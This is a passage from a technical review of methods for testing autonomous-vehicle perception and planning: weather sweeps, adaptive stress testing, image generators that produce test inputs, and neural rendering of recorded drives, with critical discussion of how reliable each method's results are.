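A simpler approach is to test every combination of a few severity levels. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes 972 such scenarios in CARLA, which combine three levels of each of five weather settings with four degrees of occlusion. A car approached a stop sign at 30 mph, and the average confidence of five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres. Fog and a low sun harmed detection most. On a rainy night, with an ambulance hiding part of the sign, confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres from the sign, fell to 0.55 at 14 metres and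 reached 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares detectors in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and found darkness the hardest.

A sweep shows both where perception works and where it fails, and engineers can later weight each combination by how often that weather occurs. However, the number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of levels. Using five levels instead of three would have increased it from 972 to 12,500.

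Choosing the settings adaptively reduces the number of tests needed. Li, Cao and colleagues tested three camera detectors on images with nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain, or 729 combinations. A detector passed if its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was at least 0.65. Their method, ALONSO, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, then tests the setting likely to most reduce uncertainty about which others pass. For combinations of three conditions, it needed about 69 tests on average to map the boundary between passing and failing. It reached the required accuracy in all 190 runs, while random selection did so in 58 with up to 128 tests.

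In two runs, though, ALONSO stopped too early and missed one of only six or thirteen failing settings. Small failure regions are easy to miss, as when surrogates missed Bernhard's one-degree strip of sun heights. The failure boundary also differs between detectors. YOLO11s scored highest on clear images but was the only one of the three to fail at half-intensity fog and maximum darkness.

AST varies the disturbance from one moment to the next, unlike a sweep or ALONSO. This is how it found the aircraft's pendulum motion and the single lidar scan in which 15 missing points reversed a vehicle's heading. In Delecki and colleagues' experiment, the closest thing to a sweep is random search, because it draws ordinary noise at fixed levels of rain. In heavy rain, AST's search for harmful sequences found failures in twice as many scenes as random search did. None of these studies ran AST and a full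 sweep on the same system, so it is unclear how many of the failures AST found would also have been found by a sweep.

### Are the likelihoods justified?

Adaptive search finds more failures than random testing in these experiments, but the evidence that those failures are likely is much weaker. In the lidar tests, the likelihood describes the noise at a given rain rate, not how often it rains that hard. The score for a failure at 40 mm per hour therefore isn't reduced to reflect how rare such rain is, and engineers can't use the scores to decide whether to fix a failure in heavy rain before one in fog.

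The score also covers the entire scan. In the heavy-rain tests, the noise moved or removed about 4 percent of all points, and most of them were probably unrelated to the vehicle that the software lost. So one failure can score higher than another because of noise on a distant building.

Delecki and colleagues also assume that the disturbances are independent from one sweep to the next. This is reasonable for falling rain. A large drop falls several metres per second, so in the twentieth of a second between sweeps it moves well out of a beam that is about 6 centimetres wide at 20 metres. The assumption is less reasonable for spray from a truck or water on the sensor's cover, which can affect the same part of the view for many sweeps.

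It is also uncertain how realistic LISA's simulated rain is. Kilic and colleagues tested three detectors on scans recorded in clear weather, simulated rain and real rain. Real rain lowered average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, by 16 to 22 points, while LISA's rain lowered it by 28 to 32. Two other rain models were further off, lowering it by 5 to 8 points and 48 to 53 points. The real-rain scans came from different scenes, perhaps with lighter rain, so the gap doesn't prove that LISA's rain degrades detection too much. Training on LISA's rain improved all three detectors in real rain by 2 to 6 points, which suggests that LISA reproduces part of real rain's effect.

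Results from fog models also depend on the models' assumptions. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) found that the method of modelling droplets clearly changed detection accuracy in strong fog. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that physics-based models often oversimplify and may misjudge how much rain and snow weaken the beam. The generator in *WeatherGen* (2025), trained on real scans, came closer to real fog, snow and rain than earlier simulators did, but realistic scans don't by themselves provide the likelihoods that AST needs.

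One way to avoid measuring the noise is to treat the disturbance model as an upper limit on the noise that the perception system must meet, as *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does for a truck. A failure rated likely is then likely for a system that only just meets the limit.

Kilic and colleagues write that a rigorous check would need scans of the same scene with and without real rain, and that no such public dataset existed in 2021. *S2R-Bench* (2025) now provides both real and simulated snow, fog and bright light for cameras, lidar and radar. Engineers can use such data to check whether a model reproduces the effect of snow or fog correctly, but they would still need weather records to know how often a car will encounter those conditions.

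## Can image generators supply the test inputs?

A weather model such as LISA can disturb sensor data only in ways that somebody has put into a formula, and nobody has a formula for every shadow across a lane marking, reflection on wet asphalt or unfamiliar roadside. An image generator, a neural network that learns from many pictures to produce similar ones, might supply this variation without anyone having to describe it.

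### From pixels to latent codes

A search could change pixels directly, but almost every combination of pixel values looks like static. Only a tiny portion of possible images are meaningful for a given task, as Riccio and Tonella point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). If the score rewards only the detector's errors, nothing keeps the search within that portion. Changing many pixels slightly is often the quickest way to cause an error, so the search tends to produce fine-grained noise, like the patterns that steered Julian and colleagues' simulated aircraft off course.

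A generator offers a smaller space to search. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and the set of all possible codes is its latent space. Neighbouring codes usually produce similar pictures, so a small step may change the light or the shape of an object instead of adding noise. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with three kinds of generator. Their largest pictures had 150,528 colour values, while the codes for them had between 128 and 16,384 numbers.

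### One search loop

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, present a method called MIRAGE. They tested it on MapTR, a neural network that draws a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from six camera images. The search works as follows:

1. Encode the six images of a real scene as latent codes.
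2. Add a shift to each code, changing no number in it by more than 0.5.
3. Mix in some random noise, let the generator remove it in six steps, and decode the result into new images. The generator also receives the true road layout, which is meant to keep the lanes where they were.
4. Run MapTR on the new images.
5. Score its output, for example by how confident it still is about the road boundaries.
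6. Calculate how each number in the shift affected the score, adjust the shift and return to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

Step 6 needs access to the internals of both the generator and MapTR. Maryam and colleagues instead treat the classifier as a black box and use an evolutionary search. Each round keeps the 10 best of 25 codes, and the search makes larger random changes whenever progress stalls. The score is the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a negative score means a misclassification.

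In 100 scenes from nuScenes, MIRAGE reduced the average number of road boundaries that MapTR detected from 8.1 to 3.4, a drop of 57.7 percent. An attack on the pixels reduced it by 72 percent. When the goal was to create false boundaries, MIRAGE added 1.9 per scene, while the pixel attack removed 1.8. With the boundaries suppressed, a simple path planner left the road in 52 percent of scenes. On unaltered images, the planner left the road in up to 28 percent of the scenes that Wang, Song and colleagues had picked as MapTR's worst.

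It is less clear that realistic shadows and wet roads caused these errors. A filter that smooths out fine noise restored 81 percent of the detections lost to the pixel attack but only 36 percent of those lost to MIRAGE, so MIRAGE evidently changes more than fine noise. Steering the search towards "a road with shadows" also left the 57.7 percent drop unchanged. But in a smaller test on three scenes, 45.5 percent of detections disappeared with the shift limited to 0.08, where the measured change to the images was only about 1 percent of the brightness range. At the full limit of 0.5, the loss was 54.5 percent. Most of the loss in those scenes therefore came from changes that were probably too faint to look like a new shadow, or perhaps from simply regenerating the images.

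The researchers also copied two of the generated patterns in chalk on a closed road. MapTR then missed a lane divider in one case and detected a pedestrian crossing that didn't exist in the other. So marks on a real road can mislead MapTR, but showing that the specific patterns mattered would require a comparison with arbitrary chalk marks. All the main results come from one generator and one mapping network.

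### GANs, diffusion models and text prompts

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a picture generator against a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated, which makes the generator's pictures more realistic. A GAN produces a picture in one pass, which took 21 milliseconds for Maryam and colleagues' largest pictures. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, which took 1.9 seconds. For a search that runs the maximum of 250 rounds with 25 pictures each, generating the pictures would take about two minutes with the GAN and more than three hours with the diffusion model.

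Diffusion models produced more usable tests of complex photographs in the same study, and they can start from a partly noisy version of a real image, as MIRAGE does. (They can also generate vehicle trajectories that end in failure instead of images, as in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).)

Many diffusion models accept a text prompt, so a search can vary words such as "fog" or "night" instead of the code. Engineers can read the words that the search finds, but words give only coarse control. When Wang, Song and colleagues varied the numerical form of the prompt, the whole scene tended to change, not just the road surface.

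In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) leave the diffusion model unchanged and train a separate add-on network for each test until the generated image causes the chosen error. They tested image classifiers and the object detector YOLOv8 on generated road scenes. Their method found 20 to 100 percent more relevant failures than two latent-space searches in a similar time, but like MIRAGE it needs access to the internals of the system under test.

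### Repainting everything except the object

*AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) keeps the object and replaces its background. A segmentation program outlines the object, such as a white car. A diffusion model, either Stable Diffusion 2.0 or the more detailed Stable Diffusion XL, then paints a new background from a prompt that may specify fog, glare or a dust storm. At each step of noise removal, the method adjusts the picture to increase the error of an object detector such as Faster R-CNN. Since the object's pixels stay the same, the generator can't erase the car that the detector is supposed to find.

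In 6.58 percent of the generated images, the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or reported something that wasn't there. This figure may rest on only five failures, since the study compares 76 generated car images with the original and 5 out of 76 is 6.58 percent. To know how much the guidance contributed, one would also need the failure rate of unguided images from the same prompts.

Zarei and colleagues examined a separate set of 81 car images on which the detector failed, looking for likely causes. Missed detections often coincided with low-contrast fog and rain. In one common error, the detector classified a car as a truck when part of the road was visible behind the car's roof. They also asked GPT-4o, a model that can describe images, to explain the failures from maps of where the detector had focused. For car images without a failure, its explanations were right only 17 percent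 of the time, because it tended to suggest failures that hadn't happened.

Some pictures contained uneven road markings or unnatural text. Keeping the object's pixels is also unrealistic, because real fog would dim the car as well as the background. The detector may therefore have failed on pictures that no camera could take. The failures persisted when the researchers turned failing images into short videos, but this is weak evidence that a failure would last while a real car approached, because the video generator bases every frame on the first one.

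### Repainting a whole drive

A single image can't show whether an error makes a car leave the road. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore put the generator inside a closed loop. The simulator computes the car's movement and renders the camera image, and the generator repaints that image before the driving software receives it. The software's steering then determines the next image.

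They compared three ways of repainting. Instruction editing follows a command such as "change season to autumn" and may alter any part of the picture. Inpainting repaints everything except the road. The third method adds a refinement pass over the whole picture, guided by the edges in the original. An automated check rejects pictures in which the road's outline has changed too much.

Diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image and could render consecutive frames inconsistently. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a faster network to imitate the diffusion models' output for each condition. It took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by only 2 percent.

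They tested four lane-keeping systems under nine conditions, including sunshine, forest and dust storm. Adding up the collisions and departures from the lane gives 600 failures:

| Method | Failures | Images rejected by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 411 | about 48% |
| Inpainting | 97 | less than 1% |
| Inpainting with refinement | 92 | 12% |

The simulator's own weather and lighting settings produced 31 failures. But more than two thirds of the 600 came from instruction editing, whose pictures human assessors rated the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of realism may itself have misled the software. Refinement produced the most realistic pictures and the fewest failures. The conditions were fixed in advance, so this isn't a search, but retraining on the images reduced failures under the simulator's own settings by 35 percent on average.

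In a second experiment in CARLA, a system using cameras and lidar ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles when the images were repainted to show different conditions, but did neither with the original images. The automated check compares the areas that traffic lights cover, not their colours, so it could miss a red light that the network had repainted green. The researchers also excluded conditions that change a road's grip, such as snow and rain, because their method alters only what the car sees.

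### Proofs over a generator's images

A small latent space also makes formal verification more practical. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used the same camera-based taxiing network in which Julian and colleagues had found failures. They trained a GAN to produce the runway image for a given sideways position and heading. Two more latent variables represented other variation, such as whether a painted dash was visible.

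Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool computed the range of steering commands that any latent code could cause. They used these ranges to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from most starting positions, except those near the edge where it pointed outwards. If it started anywhere on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it would settle near the centre within 16 seconds.

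This doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and those don't include Julian and colleagues' noise patterns. The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. To check coverage, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. One candidate generator did poorly because it had learned to draw only the gaps between the painted dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered images showing the dashes. But the measure can't detect what the training images lack, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method describes the full range of images a system might encounter.

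### Is the detector wrong, or the picture?

Suppose a generator erases the pedestrian from 2 percent of its pictures, and a detector misses 1 percent of the pedestrians that remain. The detector will then report no pedestrian in about three of every 100 pictures, and it will be right about two of them. If testers assume that every picture still contains its pedestrian, they will count all three as detector failures, although two thirds are the generator's mistakes. A search for failures can raise that share, because a picture with the pedestrian erased scores as well as one in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

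Riccio and Tonella separate two requirements for generated pictures. A picture is valid if people can confidently assign it to one of the classes in the task. It preserves its label if they assign it to the same class as the original. They asked 220 people to judge misclassified pictures from five test generators. One generator, SINVAD, changes latent codes. When it was applied to photographs of house numbers, people considered 90 percent of its pictures valid, but only 9 percent of the valid ones still showed the original digit. The classifier may have classified many of the other valid pictures correctly.

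Maryam and colleagues had two judges assess each picture in their comparison. This table shows how many of the apparent misclassifications the judges confirmed as both valid and label-preserving, for the smaller of two step sizes. The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a simpler generator that learns to compress pictures into codes and rebuild them.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
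| Handwritten digits | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 44 |
| House numbers | 7 of 33 | 5 of 36 | 15 of 66 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 5 of 32 | 4 of 46 | 29 of 78 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 39 of 86 |
| Pizzas | 21 of 25 | 36 of 87 | 65 of 71 |

Even with the same diffusion model, the confirmed share of failures ranges from 14 percent for digits to 92 percent for pizzas. These rates can't be applied to pedestrians, but they show that a failure count means little until someone has checked the images.

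This check is especially important for methods that deliberately move towards another class, such as the one in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports that staying closer to the centre of the latent space raised the share of digit tests that people accepted from 44 to 80 percent, although the sample was small.

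Human judgement is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The two tools that Riccio and Tonella tested measure how well a VAE can rebuild a picture, on the assumption that it rebuilds unfamiliar ones less well. The tools rated 84 percent of pictures valid, and their ratings matched human judgements 78 percent of the time. They accepted every picture that SINVAD made from a large collection of photographs, while people accepted 60 percent. They rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from another generator, although people considered 61 percent of them valid.

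Baresi and colleagues checked their road comparison against human judgement on 87 pairs of images. The comparison wrongly accepted three pairs and wrongly rejected 16. They report the three wrong acceptances as 3 percent of all pairs, but the comparison accepted only 51 pairs, so about 6 percent of the accepted pairs showed a different road.

Another option is to use a second detector to check that the object is still there. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts pedestrians and cars into real driving images, an independent detector found the inserted object in 99.3 percent of the samples tested, so poor image editing is unlikely to explain most failures to react. Used as a filter, though, this check would also discard pedestrians that people can see but that are hard for every detector, and these are among the cases engineers most want to find.

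Wang, Song and colleagues had two AI models that interpret images judge whether pictures looked realistic. The models accepted 80 and 84 percent of MIRAGE's pictures, compared with 97 and 99 percent of the originals. Their agreement on individual pictures was low, with a kappa of 0.12 to 0.18, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this partly to the models answering "yes" for most pictures. The scores are stronger evidence for ranking MIRAGE above the pixel attack than for judging any one picture.

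Generated images can also look realistic but show an impossible scene. MIRAGE edits each camera's view separately, so a shadow in the front view may not continue into the neighbouring view. Scenes rebuilt from real drives avoid this problem because all the cameras share one three-dimensional model.

### Why latent density is not road frequency

Adaptive stress testing needs a likelihood for each disturbance, but the density of a latent code may not provide a realistic one. Designers choose the distribution of codes for convenience before training begins, often using a normal distribution because its density is easy to calculate. Katz and colleagues chose a uniform distribution, which gives every code the same density, so density couldn't show which images were more likely. They later cut off the outer part of the range, 36 percent of the latent space, because it often produced flawed images,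 regardless of how often an aircraft encounters such views.

How often a generator produces a kind of image depends on how much of the latent space maps to it. Suppose a single number z, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, sets the height of the sun. One generator places the sun at 90z degrees and another at 90z² degrees. Both draw z the same way and cover the same range of heights, but the sun is below 10 degrees in 11 percent of the first generator's images and 33 percent of the second's.

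At best, training makes these shares match those in the training pictures, which may differ from those on the road. Katz and colleagues' training images covered the width of the runway evenly, although a well-steered aircraft spends most of its time near the centre. Image generators are particularly weak on rare conditions. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a review of 91 studies, lists poor generalisation to underrepresented data among the common problems.

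When codes are long, a code's density is a poor guide to how often similar codes are drawn, even if the generator reproduces road frequencies perfectly. Maryam and colleagues' diffusion codes each contain 16,384 numbers. A normal distribution over that many numbers has its highest density where every number is zero, about e⁸¹⁹² times the density at a typical code. Random draws practically never land near that point because the region around it is so small. A search for the failure with the highest latent density would therefore move towards codes that the generator almost never receives.

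Prompts don't specify how often the conditions they describe occur. Baresi and colleagues gave dust storms as many simulation steps as sunshine, so their 600 failures don't indicate how often a car would fail.

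## What do scenes rebuilt from real drives add?

Delecki and colleagues replayed recorded drives, which couldn't change in response to the car's actions. Image generators can produce scenes that do change, but the images may be inconsistent between neighbouring cameras or consecutive frames. Neural rendering avoids both problems by turning a recorded drive into a three-dimensional model. A simulator can then compute what the cameras and lidar would have received at positions the car never occupied.

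### From a recording to a scene

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that represents a scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it outputs a colour and an opacity. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera into the scene, samples points along it and blends their colours:

C = Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of point i, and αᵢ is its opacity, from 0 to 1. The weight wᵢ is smaller when closer points block part of the view. For example, if a ray passes through a point with opacity 0.1 and then reaches a car with opacity 0.9, the car contributes (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 81 percent of its colour to the pixel.

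Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between computed and recorded pixels. It requires only images and the camera's position for each one, according to *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), although lidar measurements improve the geometry of street scenes.

3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, called Gaussians, and projects them directly onto the image. *SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiance fields take hours to train for each scene and render one or two images per second, while Gaussian splatting trains faster and renders in real time.

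Testing also requires moving the other road users, so *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models the fixed background and each road user separately. Moving a vehicle's bounding box moves the vehicle, and the renderer fills in its unseen sides using what it has learned from other vehicles. A camera detector trained on real images had a mean average precision of 40.9 on real images and 40.2 on images rendered from the same positions. The score fell to 37.0 on images rendered from a path shifted 2 metres sideways. No real images exist from the shifted path, so part of that drop may come from the new viewpoint rather than the rendering.

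*NeuRAD* (Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues, 2024) models the sensors in more detail. A lidar scan takes about a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 m/s moves 3 metres, so the simulator computes each beam from where the car was when the beam was fired. It also learns from the recordings how likely a beam is to return nothing, which often happens with glass or wet roads.

### What a search can vary

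*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses NeuRAD in a closed loop. NeuRAD renders the camera images for the car's current position, and the driving software plans a path from them. A simple vehicle model then moves the car, and NeuRAD renders the next images.

A search can change another vehicle's path, remove the vehicle, replace it with one of a different shape, or insert a new one. Lighting is harder to vary because the model stores each object's colours as they appeared in the recording. A vehicle recorded in bright sun still looks sunlit when inserted into a scene recorded at dusk. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an inserted vehicle's colours to the surrounding light and adds a shadow beneath it. This makes the vehicle fit the scene but doesn't change the time of day. Yang and colleagues left control of lighting and weather to future work. A search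 for dangerous sun heights, like Bernhard's, is therefore still easier in a conventional simulator.

Fine surface patterns are also hard to reproduce. *AdvScene* (2026) warns that the usual methods of editing Gaussian scenes can alter the small details that make an adversarial sticker work. A search over such patterns could therefore miss a harmful one.

### Searching over the shape of a vehicle

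In *Adv3D* (2023), researchers at the self-driving company Waabi searched for vehicle shapes that cause errors in lidar-based driving software. They used 100 recorded highway scenes, each 20 seconds long. They rebuilt each scene's surfaces from lidar data and traced simulated laser beams against them, rather than using a neural renderer.

The researchers summarised a library of vehicle designs, from city cars to pick-ups, as a short list of numbers that control properties such as width and height. The search could vary each number only within the range found in the library. In each scene, it replaced the closest vehicle ahead and used Bayesian optimisation to try 100 shapes. Each shape's score combined detection errors, prediction errors and the discomfort of the planned path.

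They ran this search once in closed loop and once in open loop, where the car followed its recorded path. They then tested all the shapes in closed loop:

| Shape of the vehicle ahead | Average precision | Recall | Jerk of the test vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 89.4% | 0.331 m/s³ |
| Found in open loop | 88.3% | 89.8% | 0.337 m/s³ |
| Found in closed loop | 80.1% | 84.8% | 0.401 m/s³ |

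The shapes found in open loop had almost no effect once the car could react. In a second driving system, perception again got worse only with the closed-loop shapes, but both kinds increased jerk (a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes), from 0.315 to 0.424 with the open-loop shapes and to 0.431 with the closed-loop ones.

In one scene, the closed-loop search found a short, wide truck that the software missed or detected with low confidence. In another, a tiny city car led to errors about a different vehicle behind the test vehicle, and the test vehicle then braked hard. The study measured errors and discomfort but not collisions. Its score also does not account for how common each shape is, so the method is a form of falsification.

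The search itself may have contributed less than the choice of shapes. In a comparison on one scene, Bayesian optimisation reduced average precision from 98.7 to 50.3 percent in 100 runs and about 20 GPU-hours. Random search reached 52.4 percent in 500 runs and 98 GPU-hours. Trying all 746 shapes in the library reached 52.7 percent, so ordinary vehicle designs lowered precision almost as much as the optimised one. It is hard to say how much time the optimiser saved without knowing how random search did after its first 100 runs.

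### Collision tests in rebuilt scenes

For NeuroNCAP, Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 recorded drives from nuScenes and added another vehicle on a collision course with the car being tested. The added vehicle was stationary in the car's lane, approached head-on or crossed from the side. If the car kept its speed and steering, it would crash after about four seconds. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the added vehicle's position, angle and speed. The scenarios were made by hand and varied at random, but a search could vary the same quantities.

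The tests covered two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. Each is a neural network that learns to turn camera images into a path, with perception and planning trained together. In some runs, a correction step moved the path away from places where the network predicted obstacles. For comparison, other runs used a simple rule to brake for any object the networks detected less than two seconds ahead.

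| Planner | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, frontal | Collisions, side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, uncorrected | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, uncorrected | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

Using the same detections as the planners, the braking rule avoided more than 90 percent of collisions with a stationary vehicle, so perception can't explain why the planners crashed so often in that scenario. The other two columns don't support this conclusion, because braking can't prevent a head-on collision and the rule ignores crossing vehicles until they are almost in front of the car.

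For those scenarios, Ljungbergh and colleagues measured how often the planners detected the other vehicle. At 5 to 15 metres, both planners detected it at least 83 percent of the time. At 15 to 25 metres, VAD detected only 64 percent of crossing vehicles, partly because its perception range extends only 15 metres to each side. A detection counted if it was within 2 metres of the vehicle's true position, which is a lenient criterion.

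Poor rendering could also have caused the crashes. On the original drives, UniAD's detection score was almost the same with real images (0.490) as with rendered ones (0.489), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. However, this check used the recorded camera positions, where rendering works best.

### Searching first and rendering later

Rendering can take up most of a search's computing time. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, needed about 1.4 GPU-hours to render 5.4 seconds of video from six cameras. They estimate that rendering every candidate in their search would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. Their method avoids this by searching without images:

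1. Copy the planning part of an end-to-end planner. Train a small adapter to convert the true positions of vehicles and lanes into the signals that planning normally receives from perception. The result is a surrogate planner that needs no images.
2. Adjust another vehicle's acceleration and steering until it threatens to collide with the surrogate. Unlike a black-box simulator, the surrogate provides gradients that show which adjustments help.
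3. Repeat this for different approach angles and timings, and keep the attack that comes closest to the car in each scene.
4. Look for an escape path that clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. Discard the scene if none exists.
5. Render the 50 remaining scenes and use them, with the escape paths as correct answers, to retrain the real planner's planning part.

The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering took another 70. Step 4 guards against the "false rejection" that Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe, and it rejected 15 percent of the attacks.

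Seyam and colleagues rendered the training scenes with a generative video model but tested the planners in NeuroNCAP's rebuilt scenes. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using the same renderer for both:

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision rate, SparseDrive | Collision rate, DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted by hand | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Found by attacking the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
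| Found by attacking the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Retraining a planner on its own failures roughly halved its collision rate without increasing collisions on ordinary nuScenes drives. DiffusionDrive improved much less when retrained on scenes found by attacking SparseDrive, so it evidently has some weaknesses that SparseDrive doesn't.

The surrogate only roughly predicts the real planner's behavior. On recorded drives, it predicted 57 percent of SparseDrive's collisions and 54 percent of DiffusionDrive's, so a search that relies on it can miss many failures. In the rendered scenes, SparseDrive itself hit the attacker in 32 of 50 cases and DiffusionDrive in 26. The surrogate also receives true positions instead of images, so the search can't target failures caused by perception errors.

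### How often is perception to blame?

Seyam and colleagues justify this shortcut with an analysis of DiffusionDrive's collisions in NeuroNCAP. They classify 95.9 percent of the collisions as planning failures because the planner had detected the other vehicle. The figure for SparseDrive was 95.8 percent.

But "detected" is a weak criterion here, because the planner only has to find the vehicle at least half of the time while it is between 5 and 35 metres away. Suppose the car in the braking example, which needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, first detects a stationary vehicle at 20 metres. It crashes because it detected the vehicle too late. But if it detects the vehicle in every frame from 20 metres down to 5, it meets the criterion, and the analysis would attribute the crash to planning.

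Such cases probably don't account for most of the collisions. When Seyam and colleagues raised the threshold from 50 to 70 percent, they still classified 89.3 percent of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 92.5 percent of SparseDrive's as planning failures. Retraining only the planning part roughly halved the collision rate, which supports the same conclusion. But better planning can also compensate for poor perception, so a rerun with the true object list would be a more direct test.

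The scenarios are also fairly easy for perception. NeuroNCAP has no rain or pedestrians, and Ljungbergh and colleagues chose vehicles that the recording car had seen closely enough to render well. The difficulty comes from the other vehicle's path, so planning would be expected to fail more often than perception. A search that varied fog or low sun could find a very different mix of causes. The figures of 95.9 percent for DiffusionDrive and 95.8 percent for SparseDrive therefore describe how these planners responded to visible vehicles, and can't be used as the share of road crashes with causes other than perception.

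### Artefacts away from the recorded path

The recording car usually drives along a street once. Its cameras move almost in a straight line, which makes the scene harder to reconstruct (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *LidaRF*). Many three-dimensional shapes can look the same from that line, and training only requires the model to reproduce the recorded images, so it can learn the wrong shapes. From a few metres to the side, these errors appear as blurred buildings, bent lane markings or holes. Ljungbergh and colleagues report artefacts when the simulated car strays far from the recorded path or comes very close to another object.

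A search for crashes also tends to produce these situations, because a run scores well when an artefact makes the detector miss a vehicle, and the search then tries more runs like it. Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 2 percent of runs near the recorded path and in 20 percent of runs farther away, where it would miss only 2 percent with real images. If random testing strays that far in 5 percent of runs, artefacts cause about 31 percent of the failures it finds. If a search spends 80 percent of its runs there, they cause about 88 percent.

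The closed loop can make the problem worse, because an artefact that causes a swerve takes the car even farther from the recorded path. None of the experiments described here measured how strongly a search favours badly rendered views, but *Adv3D* reports a similar problem with shapes. Its search occasionally settled on vehicles with oblong wheels or other flaws.

Several studies have tried to measure the loss of quality. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the overlap score between a planner's map of its surroundings and the true map fell from 46.0 in the first stage of the test to 37.6 in the second. The researchers attribute the drop in planning quality mainly to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations, not to rendering artefacts. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports that Gaussian rendering came closer to real images than CARLA's rendering did, but it compared them at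 the recorded viewpoints.

A common repair is to clean up the rendered views with a diffusion model. In *SPVC*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) give their model a map and the vehicles' bounding boxes so that it doesn't invent a different road layout. They measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of rendered and real images; lower scores mean more realistic images. With the car shifted 3 metres sideways, UniSim scored 97.5, NeuRAD 93.9 and their method 45.0.

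This repair takes about 250 seconds for a clip of 25 frames. At ten frames per second, a 20-second drive would need 34 minutes per camera, and a search with 100 runs would need more than two days. In *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2025) instead generate views from shifted positions in advance and add them to the images used for reconstruction, so they can reuse the repaired scene in every run.

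An image can look more realistic but show vehicles in less accurate positions. *SymDrive* (2025) compares several methods at a 3-metre shift. DriveDreamer4D, which uses generated video, had a better FID than plain Gaussian rendering (113.45 compared with 130.75) but a worse score for how well vehicles matched their true positions (0.457 compared with 0.498). SymDrive's own method beat both on each measure (74.82 and 0.582). If a repair moves a vehicle or a lane marking, testers may blame the detector for correctly reporting what is in the image.

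### The state of lidar rendering

A simulator can compute a lidar distance from a radiance field by averaging the distances of points along the beam, weighted as they are for colour. In UniSim, the median error was 10 centimetres, and 99.6 percent of real lidar points had a simulated counterpart. The figure was 92.2 percent for an earlier method that used reconstructed surfaces like those in *Adv3D*.

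Averaging depths along a lidar beam can give a false distance at the edge of an object. If a beam meets the edge of a car at 10 metres with opacity 0.5 and then a solid wall at 30 metres, the average is 20 metres, where there is nothing. A detector may then receive points behind the car that a real lidar wouldn't report.

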